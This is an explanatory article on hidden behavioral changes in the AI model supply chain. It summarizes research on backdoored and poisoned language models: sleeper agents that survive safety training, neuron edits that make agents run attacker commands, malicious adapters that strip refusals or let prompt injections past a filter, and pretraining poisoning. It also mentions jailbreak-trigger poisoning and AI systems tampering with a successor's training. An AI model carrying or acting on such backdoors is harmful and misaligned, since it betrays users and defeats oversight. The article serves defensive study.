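# Securing the AI model supply chain against hidden changes in behavior

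## The parts of a deployed model and who can change them

A deployed large language model is a collection of files and settings. The largest file holds the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes. Smaller files contain what software needs to load the weights and format a conversation for the model. When a developer publishes all of this for anyone to download, the model is called *open-weight*, and others can retrain it, compress it, add to it and sell access to it. The model supply chain is the route from the training data to the answer on a user's screen, including everyone who handles the model along the way. Any of these people may be able to change how the model behaves, and a customer using a chat window ordinarily has no way to notice.

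### From web pages to a chat service

Olmo 3 7B Instruct is a good model to follow through the steps below because its developer, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), published nearly everything that went into it, including the data, training code and intermediate versions. Ai2 (2026) has since released a newer family, Olmo Hybrid, but the steps are much the same for most open-weight models.

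| Step | Files and settings | Who can alter them |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Web pages, code, PDFs; the filters that select among them | Anyone who publishes online; the developer's data team |
| Pre-training | Training code, data mixture, saved checkpoints | The developer's engineers; maintainers of the software they rely on |
| Fine-tuning | Example answers, preference pairs, scored tasks | The developer's staff; outside suppliers of data |
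| Publication on a hub | Weights, configuration, tokenizer, chat template | Whoever controls the publisher's account; the hub's staff |
| Quantization | A new, smaller weight file, often with the chat template inside | Any hub user |
| Adapter loading | Adapter weights and adapter settings | The adapter's author |
| Chat service | System prompt, serving software, the server's copy of all the files | The company's staff; its cloud provider |

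*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture of 5.93 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up 76.1 percent of the mixture, academic PDFs 13.6 percent, code from GitHub 6.9 percent, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04 percent. Anyone who has put up a web page or pushed code to a public repository may therefore have contributed a little to Olmo, if the text survived filtering and the removal of duplicates, which cut Ai2's initial 252.6 billion web documents to 9.7 billion. The people who build the filters have far more influence than the author of any one page. One filter is a small model that learned to recognize good text from four outside collections of questions, answers and chats, so the editors of those collections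 have some influence too.

A shorter phase called mid-training follows, on 100 billion tokens. About 57 percent of those tokens are synthetic, based on the shares that Ettinger and colleagues give, and other companies' models generated some of them. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote web pages about mathematics. A quirk in either model could have passed into Olmo without anyone at Ai2 putting it there.

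Ai2 ended the first phase of training with long documents, which produced a *base model*, one that continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Ai2 then turned it into an assistant with three rounds of fine-tuning. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practiced on scored tasks. Each round had its own dataset, and Ai2 published a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights, after each one. Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct*, the hub page of a larger model in the same family, lists these stages for both models.

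Ai2 uploaded the result to Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026 according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Such an upload usually includes a configuration file, a tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, and a *chat template*, a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives.

From this point, people unconnected to the developer can change the model. Its seven billion weights take up about 14 GB at two bytes each, and many users want something smaller. In *Olmo 3 7B Instruct GGUF*, the hub user jondale offers a 4.5 GB quantized copy, which stores most of the weights at lower precision. The user also edited the chat template in two places so that llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, could handle a missing variable, and published both edits on the page.

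A company might next want the model to answer in the style of its own help desk. Retraining all the weights is expensive, so it loads an *adapter*, a small file of extra weights. In the common LoRA type, the adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving $W + BA$ (up to a scaling factor). If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin side of $A$ and $B$ is 8, the adapter has 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in $W$. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* describes the files: one with the extra weights, one with settings, and a README that the software doesn't need. The settings include a field for the exact version of the base model. Hugging Face's example leaves that field empty, so the software would apply the adapter to whatever version was there. A company can also merge the adapter into the base weights, but Hugging Face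 warns that it can't unmerge them afterward.

Finally, the company puts the model on its own server or a cloud provider's. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, accepts weights, configuration files and an optional custom chat template. The template can be in any of three differently named files, according to AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*. The company then writes a *system prompt*, the instructions that go before every user's conversation. Anyone with permission to edit that text can change the system prompt without knowing anything about machine learning.

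### What counts as a hidden change

A *hidden change* is an undisclosed alteration to any part of a deployed model that changes its behavior, whoever made it. jondale, who has no visible connection to Ai2, altered the chat template and nearly every byte of the weights in their copy of Olmo, but these are not hidden changes because the download page describes them. Downloaders must still trust that description unless they check it themselves. They could extract the template to confirm that it contains only the two disclosed edits. To check the weights, they would have to repeat the conversion with the same version of llama.cpp, which jondale also gives. An undisclosed third edit to the template would still be a hidden change, though nothing suggests that there is one.

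Ordinary training flaws differ from deliberate tampering. Ai2's web filter kept only English documents, so poor answers in Polish would be expected even if nobody had tampered with anything. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that New Zealand's cyber security agency issued jointly with agencies in Canada, Japan, the United States and elsewhere, likewise distinguishes low-quality or biased data from data poisoning because the former is "not an intentional attack". But a user who sees only a skewed answer cannot tell which of the two caused it.

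Security writers also call a model "malicious" when its file can attack the computer that loads it, even if the model's behavior is unchanged. Such attacks are possible because some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works for Pickle, a Python file format. To load a Pickle file, the computer follows a list of steps for rebuilding an object, which may include fetching a function from elsewhere on the machine and calling it. An attacker who writes the list can therefore run commands on the computer of anyone who opens the file. This is called *unsafe serialization*, and it can leave the weights in the file exactly as the developer trained them.

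Newer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF close off this route by allowing only data, but they have not replaced Pickle. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found Pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3 percent. The most popular file, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month. Eliminating Pickle would not eliminate hidden changes, because weights trained to misbehave are only numbers and load from a Safetensors file without running any hostile code for a malware scanner to find. A break-in can also lead to a hidden change, since an attacker whose code is already running on a server could alter the model there.

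### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Information security traditionally has three aims. *Confidentiality* means keeping secrets from people who should not have them, *integrity* means keeping data and systems free of tampering, and *availability* means keeping them running. A thief who copies a company's weights breaches confidentiality without changing the model. An attacker who floods the data center with traffic harms availability. Hidden changes violate integrity. *AI Integrity*, a report by Banerjee and Aarne (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines integrity for AI systems as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". Banerjee and Aarne consider it neglected compared with the other two aims. Companies prevent outages because outages cost them money, and the research organization RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft, but nothing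 comparable exists for tampering.

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity by their aim. *Sabotage* makes a model less capable or more expensive to run, while *subversion* makes it serve someone else. They expect sabotage to be fairly easy to catch because a weakened model scores worse on tests, but that may be optimistic. In an earlier essay, Banerjee concedes that an attack could harm a model's real work without changing its test scores, and cites Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings.

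Banerjee and Aarne describe several degrees of subversion. They consider a steady political slant the mildest, since evaluators can find it by asking enough political questions. They consider secret loyalties the most severe, in which a model works for someone's interests across many situations without needing a cue. Backdoors fall between the two. A *backdoor* is a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular condition, called the *trigger*, is met. The trigger can be a word, a topic, a date or something else in the model's input.

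An attacker choosing a backdoor's trigger has to balance how much software it affects against how easily it is discovered. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional coding model that plants security holes when working on American software. In the essay, Banerjee doubts that such a backdoor would go unnoticed, because a trigger that broad would probably go off during testing before release. An obscure phrase would be a much safer trigger for the attacker, but only software containing the phrase would be at risk. An attacker who already has access to the target's files can get around this limit by adding the phrase to them.

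Banerjee and Aarne think nation-states are the most likely to tamper with a model, given their money, skill and record of attacks on nuclear programs and industrial control systems. They rate insiders and terrorist organizations as moderately likely. The insiders include foreign recruits, employees with a grievance and company executives, while terrorist organizations would mostly be limited to crude poisoning of public data. Their list also includes AI systems with goals of their own, which might tamper with the training of a successor. They leave out cybercriminals, reasoning that tampering with a model takes more skill than ransomware or data theft and pays less.

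The report is about the most advanced developers, and some of its judgments do not carry over to a model like Olmo. For example, it treats direct edits to weights as a relatively minor concern because a developer can compare the damaged model with its own saved checkpoints and test records. A company that downloads a stranger's quantized copy has no such history. The case for leaving out cybercriminals also looks weaker on a hub, where anyone with an account can publish an altered copy without breaking into anything.

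### Hashes, signatures and the SolarWinds attack

The standard tools for detecting tampering are older than language models. One is the *hash*, a short fingerprint of fixed length that a hash function computes from a file of any size. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing even one byte of a 4.5 GB file produces a completely different one. The function is designed to make it infeasible in practice to construct a second file with the same hash as the first.

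Researchers use hashes to state exactly which model they worked with, because the default version in a hub repository is whatever its owner uploaded last. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of post-training, records a hash for its snapshot of each checkpoint it used, including the four from Olmo's base model to Olmo 3 7B Instruct. Anyone who downloads those snapshots later can check that they have the same files.

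Comparing hashes shows only whether two files are identical. Ai2's hashes therefore can't help a user judge jondale's copy, which wouldn't match them whether jondale had converted the model carefully or planted something in it. The user also needs a trustworthy hash to compare against, and an intruder who can replace a file on a web page can often replace the hash listed beside it.

A digital *signature* deals with the second difficulty. The publisher generates two linked numbers, a private key to keep secret and a public key to give out. To sign a file $m$, the publisher computes its hash $H(m)$ and combines it with the private key:

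$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, H(m))$$

Anyone with the public key can then run $\mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, H(m), s)$, which succeeds only if $s$ came from the matching private key and the file has not changed since. An intruder who swaps the file cannot produce a valid signature for the new one without stealing the private key or persuading its owner to sign. The user has to get the right public key once, from a trustworthy source, and can then check every file the publisher signs with the matching private key.

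A valid signature shows the user that the holder of a certain key approved certain bytes, but not that the bytes are harmless. NCSC-NZ warns that hashes and signatures on data do not detect changes made before publication. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) similarly say in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor in a model.

A *software supply chain attack* reaches its victims through a supplier they trust. The best-known example is the attack on the American company SolarWinds. In 2020 attackers who had entered its network added malicious code to Orion, its program for managing computer networks. SANS Internet Storm Center reported that customers received the code through the normal update process. SolarWinds found no sign of it in Orion's source code, and the attackers had apparently inserted it during the build, the step that turns source code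 into a finished program. A signature does not stop this kind of attack, because a company signs whatever its build produces, and the signature is valid even if that includes the intruders' code. According to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*, 18,000 customers downloaded a tainted version, and the company estimated that the attackers went on to hack fewer than 100 of them.

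### Two hard cases

The chief executive of an AI company could have its model trained to favor the executive's interests and tell only a small circle of people. The engineers would have permission to change the weights, the company would sign the result with its real key, and every hash would match. A definition based on permission would miss this change. Banerjee and Aarne's wording covers it because they write "secret *or* unauthorized", and the definition of a hidden change covers it with "whoever made it". Banerjee and Aarne single out executives among insiders because senior people can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review.

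This definition is broad. Developers constantly adjust their models without announcing every change, and read literally, the definition includes an unannounced fix to how a model formats tables. Accepting this breadth seems better than requiring harm, since someone checking a model will usually learn that it has changed well before learning whether the change does any damage. It also matters whom the change is hidden from. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secret loyalty as one that nobody has disclosed to "operators, auditors, or users", and those groups can know very different things. For example, a company's customers may never see the system prompt it uses.

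The other hard case is a backdoor that apparently nobody planted. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator publishes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. By Banerjee's account, these became so common on the social network X that Grok 4, which was trained partly on posts there, would drop its safeguards at a very short prompt associated with Pliny. Banerjee knows of no evidence that anyone intended this. Grok 4 had a backdoor, since the behavior was hidden and a particular condition triggered it, but this was not a hidden change, because nobody had set out to alter the model. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 Pliny deliberately placed text in public code repositories that were used to train another model, DeepSeek R1, with a similar effect. This was a hidden change, because Pliny intended it. An inspector with both sets of weights probably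 couldn't tell from them which backdoor was deliberate, and would have to examine the posts and repositories to work out what Pliny intended.

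## Hidden changes to weights and adapters

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment in which they used fine-tuning to plant backdoors in language models, then tried to remove them with the training developers ordinarily use to make a model safe. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning (imitating good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback (learning from people's ratings) and even adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behavior and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger better, so the model looked safer in tests but still had the backdoor.

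A likely reason is that safety training corrects only the behavior that appears during training. If no training example contains the trigger, the model doesn't misbehave during training, so there is nothing to correct.

Later work has given defenders somewhat better results. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a two-step procedure for *agents*, models that act through tools such as a command line. The defender first trains a second, harmless backdoor into the model in the hope of displacing the unknown one, and then trains the harmless one away. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56 percent of the original backdoors and the second removed almost all the rest. When models had up to four backdoors planted together, fine-tuning erased only about 36 percent of them, although removing one known backdoor often eliminated the others planted with it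 (52 of 60 in total). A company could try the two-step procedure on any model it downloads, but it wouldn't learn whether the model had contained a backdoor.

### Why weights cannot be read like source code

A reviewer can compare a program's old and new source code line by line, and object if someone has added code that checks the date and then copies a password file. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this kind of review works because developers write conventional software as explicit instructions, whereas a model learns its behavior from training data.

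An inspector can also compare two checkpoints, but the result is a list of perhaps billions of changed numbers. One weight might have gone from 0.0131 to 0.0127. No single weight stands for a date or a password, and each one's effect depends on the others. Microsoft describes a backdoored model as one that has learned a conditional instruction. That instruction exists only as a pattern across the weights, and nobody can yet reliably translate such patterns into sentences.

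The obvious alternative is to test the model, but a benchmark score is an average over the test questions. Suppose a share $p$ of the questions contains the trigger, and the model answers a share $a_0$ of the ordinary questions and $a_1$ of the triggered ones correctly. Its score is then

$$(1-p)\,a_0 + p\,a_1$$

If no question contains the trigger, $p$ is zero and the score is $a_0$, however badly the model behaves when triggered. If one question in a thousand contains it, the backdoor can lower the score by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help. A benchmark can still reveal a backdoor indirectly if planting it damaged the model's ordinary abilities, so most of the experiments below also measured those abilities.

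### Training a checkpoint further

*Sleeper Agents* took a checkpoint and continued training it. An attacker who does this needs computing power, suitable examples and a way to get the resulting model to users. Anyone can publish a fine-tuned model on a model hub under their own name, but to reach the users of another developer's model, an attacker has to replace that developer's file. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap attack. They are worried about it, though not about most other tampering with weights, and recommend signing checkpoints and verifying them at each stage of development.

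Further training can change every weight in the model, usually by small amounts. Honest fine-tuning does the same, so a comparison with the base model shows that someone trained it but reveals little about why. The training examples may reveal more. Banerjee and Aarne note that the data for a backdoor like those in *Sleeper Agents* contains the trigger in plain text, but people who download the finished model rarely see that data. The model itself may retain some of it, since Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that sleeper agents tend to memorize the examples used to implant their backdoors.

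*Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) says that people often adopt fine-tuned weights after checking little more than their leaderboard position. Leaderboards rank models by benchmark scores, which a well-made backdoor leaves unchanged.

### Editing a few neurons

An attacker can also change chosen weights directly, with little or no training. In *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft planted backdoors in three open-weight models by editing fewer than ten neurons in each. They call the method Lazarus. A *neuron* here is a unit that computes one number from the model's current state and uses it to push the output toward some words and away from others. The team chose dormant neurons, which are plentiful and have almost no effect on ordinary answers. In two of the models, switching off 128 dormant neurons in the last layer hardly changed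 the predictions.

The edited neurons respond to a trigger in the user's request or in something the agent reads while working, and make the model output a command the attacker chose. Each neuron supplies about one token of the command. Most of the tests used a short, harmless command that prints a marker. The results below are for triggers in what the agent read while working.

| Model | Neurons edited | Example runs used to fit the edit | Triggered runs with the full command |
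|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The 8B model needed very few examples, while the larger Qwen model was much less reliable with so little data. Success rates on the Qwen model and the third model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, ranged from 51 to 99.5 percent across setups, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026).

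To get these percentages, the researchers fed recorded sessions to the edited model and checked whether its predictions contained the whole command. They did not measure how often a complete attack would succeed, and they list this as a limitation. The Hacker News reports that when the 8B model generated its own text, it still produced the command in about 99 percent of triggered sessions.

The command never appeared in recorded runs without the trigger. One test on the 8B model included 2,169 such runs, and finding zero cases in that many is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14 percent. In free generation, the command appeared in 0.14 percent of untriggered sessions in one setup. At that rate, an agent handling a thousand sessions a day would produce the attacker's command by accident once or twice a day, and somebody reading its logs might notice.

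Ordinary tests would probably not have revealed the edits. On the 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, the original Qwen model solved 65.8 percent of problems on a single try, and the two edited versions solved 65.4 and 65.8 percent. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, the original solved 41 of 88 tasks and each edited version solved 37. This drop is larger, but with one attempt per task it could easily be due to chance. A user who had only the edited model would also have no original score to compare it with.

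To make the edit, an attacker must be able to change the weight file before the model goes into use, but doesn't need to control the victim's software or system prompt. An employee or someone who publishes modified models on a hub might have this access. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, adds that an attacker could also get it through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. The method changes three lists of numbers per neuron. In a model with eight billion weights, each list typically has 4,096 entries, so editing seven neurons changes about 86,000 weights, or 0.001 percent of the total. The potential damage is limited by the agent's permissions rather than the size of the edit, because a short command can download and run a longer program.

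These results weaken Banerjee and Aarne's judgment that direct edits to weights are a relatively minor concern. The examples they gave were pruning, which leaves visible zeros among the weights, and random noise, which makes the model suddenly worse at predicting text.

Both examples are crude damage, and the Lazarus edit is not. Zeng and colleagues measured how far the edited models' predictions moved on ordinary inputs using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With the larger set of examples, the average for the 8B model was 0.0022. A general inequality turns this into a limit on the average change in probability for any possible next token:

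$$\sqrt{0.0022/2} \approx 0.033$$

The average change was therefore at most about 3 percentage points, too small to look like the sudden decline Banerjee and Aarne had in mind.

Their conclusion still holds for a developer who compares the weights themselves. Comparing them with the saved original would show large changes to a few neurons and no other changes. The comparison is harder for someone who downloads a fine-tuned or quantized copy, because these legitimate processes change almost all of the base model's weights. Zeng and colleagues still recommend it, because their edit makes large changes in only a few places. Pogorelec quotes one of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, as saying that reliable detection requires the original weights. However, the team also built a detector that works without them and catches most of the team's own edits.

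Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, but publishing an edited model is possible. According to Zeng and colleagues, the company Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J-6B in 2023 to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face as a demonstration. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. The skill required may also be falling. In February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, discovered the core idea behind Lazarus on its own. That further weakens Banerjee and Aarne's case for leaving cybercriminals off their list of likely attackers.

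### Loading an adapter

An attacker who publishes an adapter doesn't have to touch the base model at all, because the software adds the product of the adapter's two thin matrices on loading, giving $W' = W + BA$. Llama-2-7B, an older model from Meta, has feed-forward matrices that turn 4,096 numbers into 11,008. One such matrix has $11{,}008 \times 4{,}096$, or about 45.1 million, weights. An adapter of rank 16, meaning that the thin side of $A$ and $B$ is 16, needs

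$$16 \times (11{,}008 + 4{,}096) = 241{,}664$$

numbers for it, about 0.5 percent as many. The product $BA$ is nevertheless as large as $W$, so the adapter can alter all 45.1 million weights at once. The low rank limits the pattern of those changes. The matrix $A$ reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and whatever the adapter adds to this layer's output depends on those 16 alone. This is a tight limit for learning a broad new skill, but a backdoor only has to recognize one condition and respond to it.

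To attack through a malicious adapter, an attacker needs an account on a model hub and a user who chooses to load the adapter. The base model's file doesn't change, so its hash and signature still verify even though the combined model misbehaves. While the adapter is in a separate file, an inspector can see it and test the model with and without it. Merging the adapter into the base model produces a single set of altered weights, so the inspector no longer has a separate adapter to see or remove.

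Adapters tend to get less scrutiny than base models. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) observes that people usually get base models from established sources, whereas adapters circulate on hubs as small reusable files. Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of user-uploaded adapters, and Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, writes that people often deploy them after at most a quick sanity check. Many companies and researchers test a popular base model, so a user can rely partly on their work, but an adapter for one narrow task may have only a few users and an unknown author. An adapter's small size may also be falsely reassuring. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack!*, fit both a useful skill and a backdoor into an adapter of about 10 MB for Llama-2-7B, a 14 GB model.

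Liu and colleagues planted backdoors in two adapters for that model, one for coding and one for mathematics. In one experiment, the backdoor was meant to make the model mention an unrelated company when asked about a certain company. The unrelated name appeared in 85 percent of answers with the coding adapter and 92.5 percent with the mathematics adapter, but in none with the clean versions. The adapters remained almost as useful, with the coding score falling from 19.8 to 19.4 percent and the mathematics score from 30.2 to 29.9 percent, both still above the base model's scores. In another experiment, the positivity of the coding adapter's answers about a politician fell from 73 to 30 on a scale from 0 to 100.

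An adapter can also remove a model's safeguards. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that merged a backdoored adapter with an ordinary one, without further training. The refusal rate of a four-billion-weight Qwen model on 99 jailbreak prompts fell from 98–99 percent to 9–10 percent, while its performance on ordinary tasks stayed nearly the same. A Llama model in the same experiments refused only 0–2 percent of the prompts before the attack, which left little room for the rate to fall.

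Lelle attacked a security tool, an adapter that turns a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights into a filter for *prompt injections*, inputs that try to hijack an AI system. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples, about 4 percent of the training data. All 60 attacks in the test set got past the filter when the trigger was placed in front of them, compared with one of 60 for a clean adapter. Without the trigger, both adapters classified 95.7 percent of the test prompts correctly, so a company checking the filter on ordinary prompts would have seen no difference. However, the task is easy for an attacker because the backdoor only has to switch a one-word answer.

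The size of the adapter made some difference. With the same number of poisoned examples, rank 8 adapters let through an average of 53 percent of triggered attacks, while rank 16 and 32 adapters let through all of them. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was about the same at every rank. A larger base model made the attack easier. With only five poisoned examples, a seven-billion-weight Qwen model let through 58 percent of triggered attacks, while the smaller one let through none.

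The backdoors also responded to more than the exact phrase Lelle had trained them on. The trigger cited a technical document, and the small Qwen model reacted to citations of other documents in the same series 96 percent of the time. On a small Llama model, the everyday word at the start of the phrase became the trigger, and the backdoor activated for 90 percent of attacks that followed any opening beginning with that word. An attacker may therefore create a much broader trigger than intended, which makes an accidental discovery more likely. A defender can't count on this, because a different trigger phrase produced a narrower backdoor that didn't respond to any other kind of phrase in the same tests.

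Liu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody can directly verify from an adapter's weights whether it has been tampered with. Lelle's results suggest that this depends on the model. For the small Qwen model, one statistic computed from the weights separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly, scoring 1.0 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. For the version with seven billion weights, the same statistic scored only 0.65, because the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did.

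## Hidden changes introduced through training data

Someone without access to a model's weights may still be able to change them by supplying some of the data the developer trains it on. Doing this deliberately is called *data poisoning*. It leaves the developer with no clean original for comparison, since the first checkpoint saved after training already contains any backdoor the data introduced. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned data the main threat to a model's integrity.

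### How a pattern in the examples becomes a backdoor

Fine-tuning on example answers adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make those answers more probable. For requests $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, it reduces the quantity

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A poisoned example counts in this sum the same way a clean one does. If a behavior appears in every example that meets some condition and in no others, the model can lower $L$ by learning to behave that way when the condition is met.

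Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a demonstration from the security company AISLE, fine-tuned adapters for five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, mostly on 2,500 examples of bug fixes. In 802 of them, the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and the correct fix included one extra, harmless line that prints a marker. The other 1,698 fixes did not have this line. Of these, 787 were for similar code from other projects, which kept the models from learning to add the line to all code in the same language.

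All five models then added the line to every kernel fix in a test with 613 kernel prompts, 463 of them about files that Mada had kept out of training. None added it in the 328 non-kernel prompts, and they still fixed the bugs correctly, though the true rate of adding the line outside kernel code could still be as high as about 0.9 percent. The models recognize kernel code from its file paths and style, so there is no trigger phrase to search for. Anyone reading the training examples would have found the extra line quickly, since almost a third contained it.

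### Public text and private examples

Anyone can try to poison pre-training data by publishing text online, but they don't know which pages will survive the developer's filters, what chat template the model will use or what later training it will go through. Fine-tuning data is harder to reach because developers usually select it privately, so an attacker may need a job at the company or one of its suppliers. Someone with that access can write examples in the format the finished model will use, and fewer training steps follow that might weaken the examples' effect.

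The two kinds of data partly overlap. Some developers fine-tune on public datasets, and some let a strong model work on live websites and train a smaller one on recordings of what it did. The owner of such a website could influence the recordings without any access to the developer.

### What 250 documents can do

In the best-known study of how much public text an attacker needs to change a model's behavior, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They mixed in documents where a trigger phrase came before meaningless text. The model was supposed to learn to produce gibberish when it saw the phrase, which is harmless and easy to measure. One hundred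 documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size.

The larger models also read far more clean text, about 20 tokens per parameter in the main experiments. The 250 documents contained roughly 420,000 tokens in total, so their share of the training data was

$$\frac{420{,}000}{20 \times 600{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0035\%$$

for the smallest model and

$$\frac{420{,}000}{20 \times 13{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

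for the largest. Many people had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models safer because their training sets are so big. On this evidence a larger clean dataset offers little protection. Banerjee and Aarne go further and cite the result as a sign that larger models are more vulnerable, but a constant number of documents means only that they are about equally vulnerable to each one.

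The 250-document result involved a very simple behavior, producing gibberish. It does not establish how many documents a more complicated behavior would take, or whether a backdoor introduced with so few would survive later safety training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behavior and included the later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into command-line agents with clean data, using the same three kinds of fine-tuning as Olmo 3. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that script at any time, even long after the model's release.

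In the most successful setup, 0.1 percent of the text was poisoned and the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. The largest agent produced the command for 92.7 percent of test prompts, compared with 51.9 percent for the middle one and 13.1 percent for the smallest. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the chance on a single attempt may be much lower. If all prompts were equally susceptible, 8 percent per attempt would be enough:

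$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^{32} \approx 0.93$$

That is still serious for an agent that handles thousands of requests. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06 percent of attempts, and their benchmark scores after pre-training were within a point of the clean models'.

How well the poisoned documents worked depended heavily on their wording. Some were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a routine software fix. With the company name as the trigger, the prose documents gave the 92.7 percent above, and the sample conversations only 3.2 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a supposed fact from the prose, which clean fine-tuning doesn't correct, but learns a way of responding from the conversations, which later conversations overwrite.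 A developer who filters chat transcripts out of web text would therefore miss the more effective documents.

However, 0.1 percent is a lot of text. In Olmo 3's pre-training mixture, it would be about 5.9 billion tokens, two and a half times as many as come from Wikipedia and Wikibooks together. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts, with a rare string as the trigger. In this test, the largest agent produced the command for 20 percent of prompts when 0.1 percent of the text was poisoned, and for 1.4 percent of prompts with only 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005 percent of the text.

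The backdoor survived but was weak, even with ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed. The two experiments differ in the behavior, the later training and the way of counting successes, and it isn't clear which difference explains the gap. Still, the gap suggests that the figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to every backdoor. Larger models could be easier to backdoor, since success rose with size in every setup, but nobody knows whether that continues far beyond 4 billion parameters.

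### Poisoned examples for coding agents

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, covers attacks that come after pre-training. It warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which was published the same month and shares three authors with the post, reports a detailed experiment of this kind.

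Syros and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, on about 2,400 recorded coding sessions and some poisoned ones. In the poisoned sessions, the trigger appears in something the agent reads while working, such as a file name, and the agent responds by using one of its tools for the attacker. Depending on the version, it deletes the user's working files, leaks the commands the user types or opens the computer to a remote connection.

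On tasks similar to those in training, the attacks succeeded in 86 to 100 percent of triggered trials. On five unfamiliar open-source projects, the success rate was 33 to 63 percent with 25 poisoned sessions for every 100 clean ones, and 84 to 95 percent with 50 for every 100.

The higher rate means roughly 1,200 poisoned sessions. They made up a quarter of the final mixture because Syros and colleagues also added a clean counterpart for each one. Someone who contributes a few examples to a large dataset would rarely control that much of it, so the results apply more to an attacker who does all the fine-tuning and then publishes the checkpoint as a helpful improvement, the situation Syros and colleagues had in mind.

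Such a checkpoint might well look like an improvement. The poisoned fine-tuning lowered the smaller model's score on command-line tasks from 31.0 to 24.1 percent. A short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks then raised it to 35.6 percent, above the original, while the backdoor's success rate rose from 94.8 to 96.2 percent. The larger model did not recover as well as the paper's summary suggests. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, fell from 54.3 to 47.4 percent and was still 47.3 percent after the extra training. The score came close to the original only when Syros and colleagues left out the runs that exceeded the time limit.

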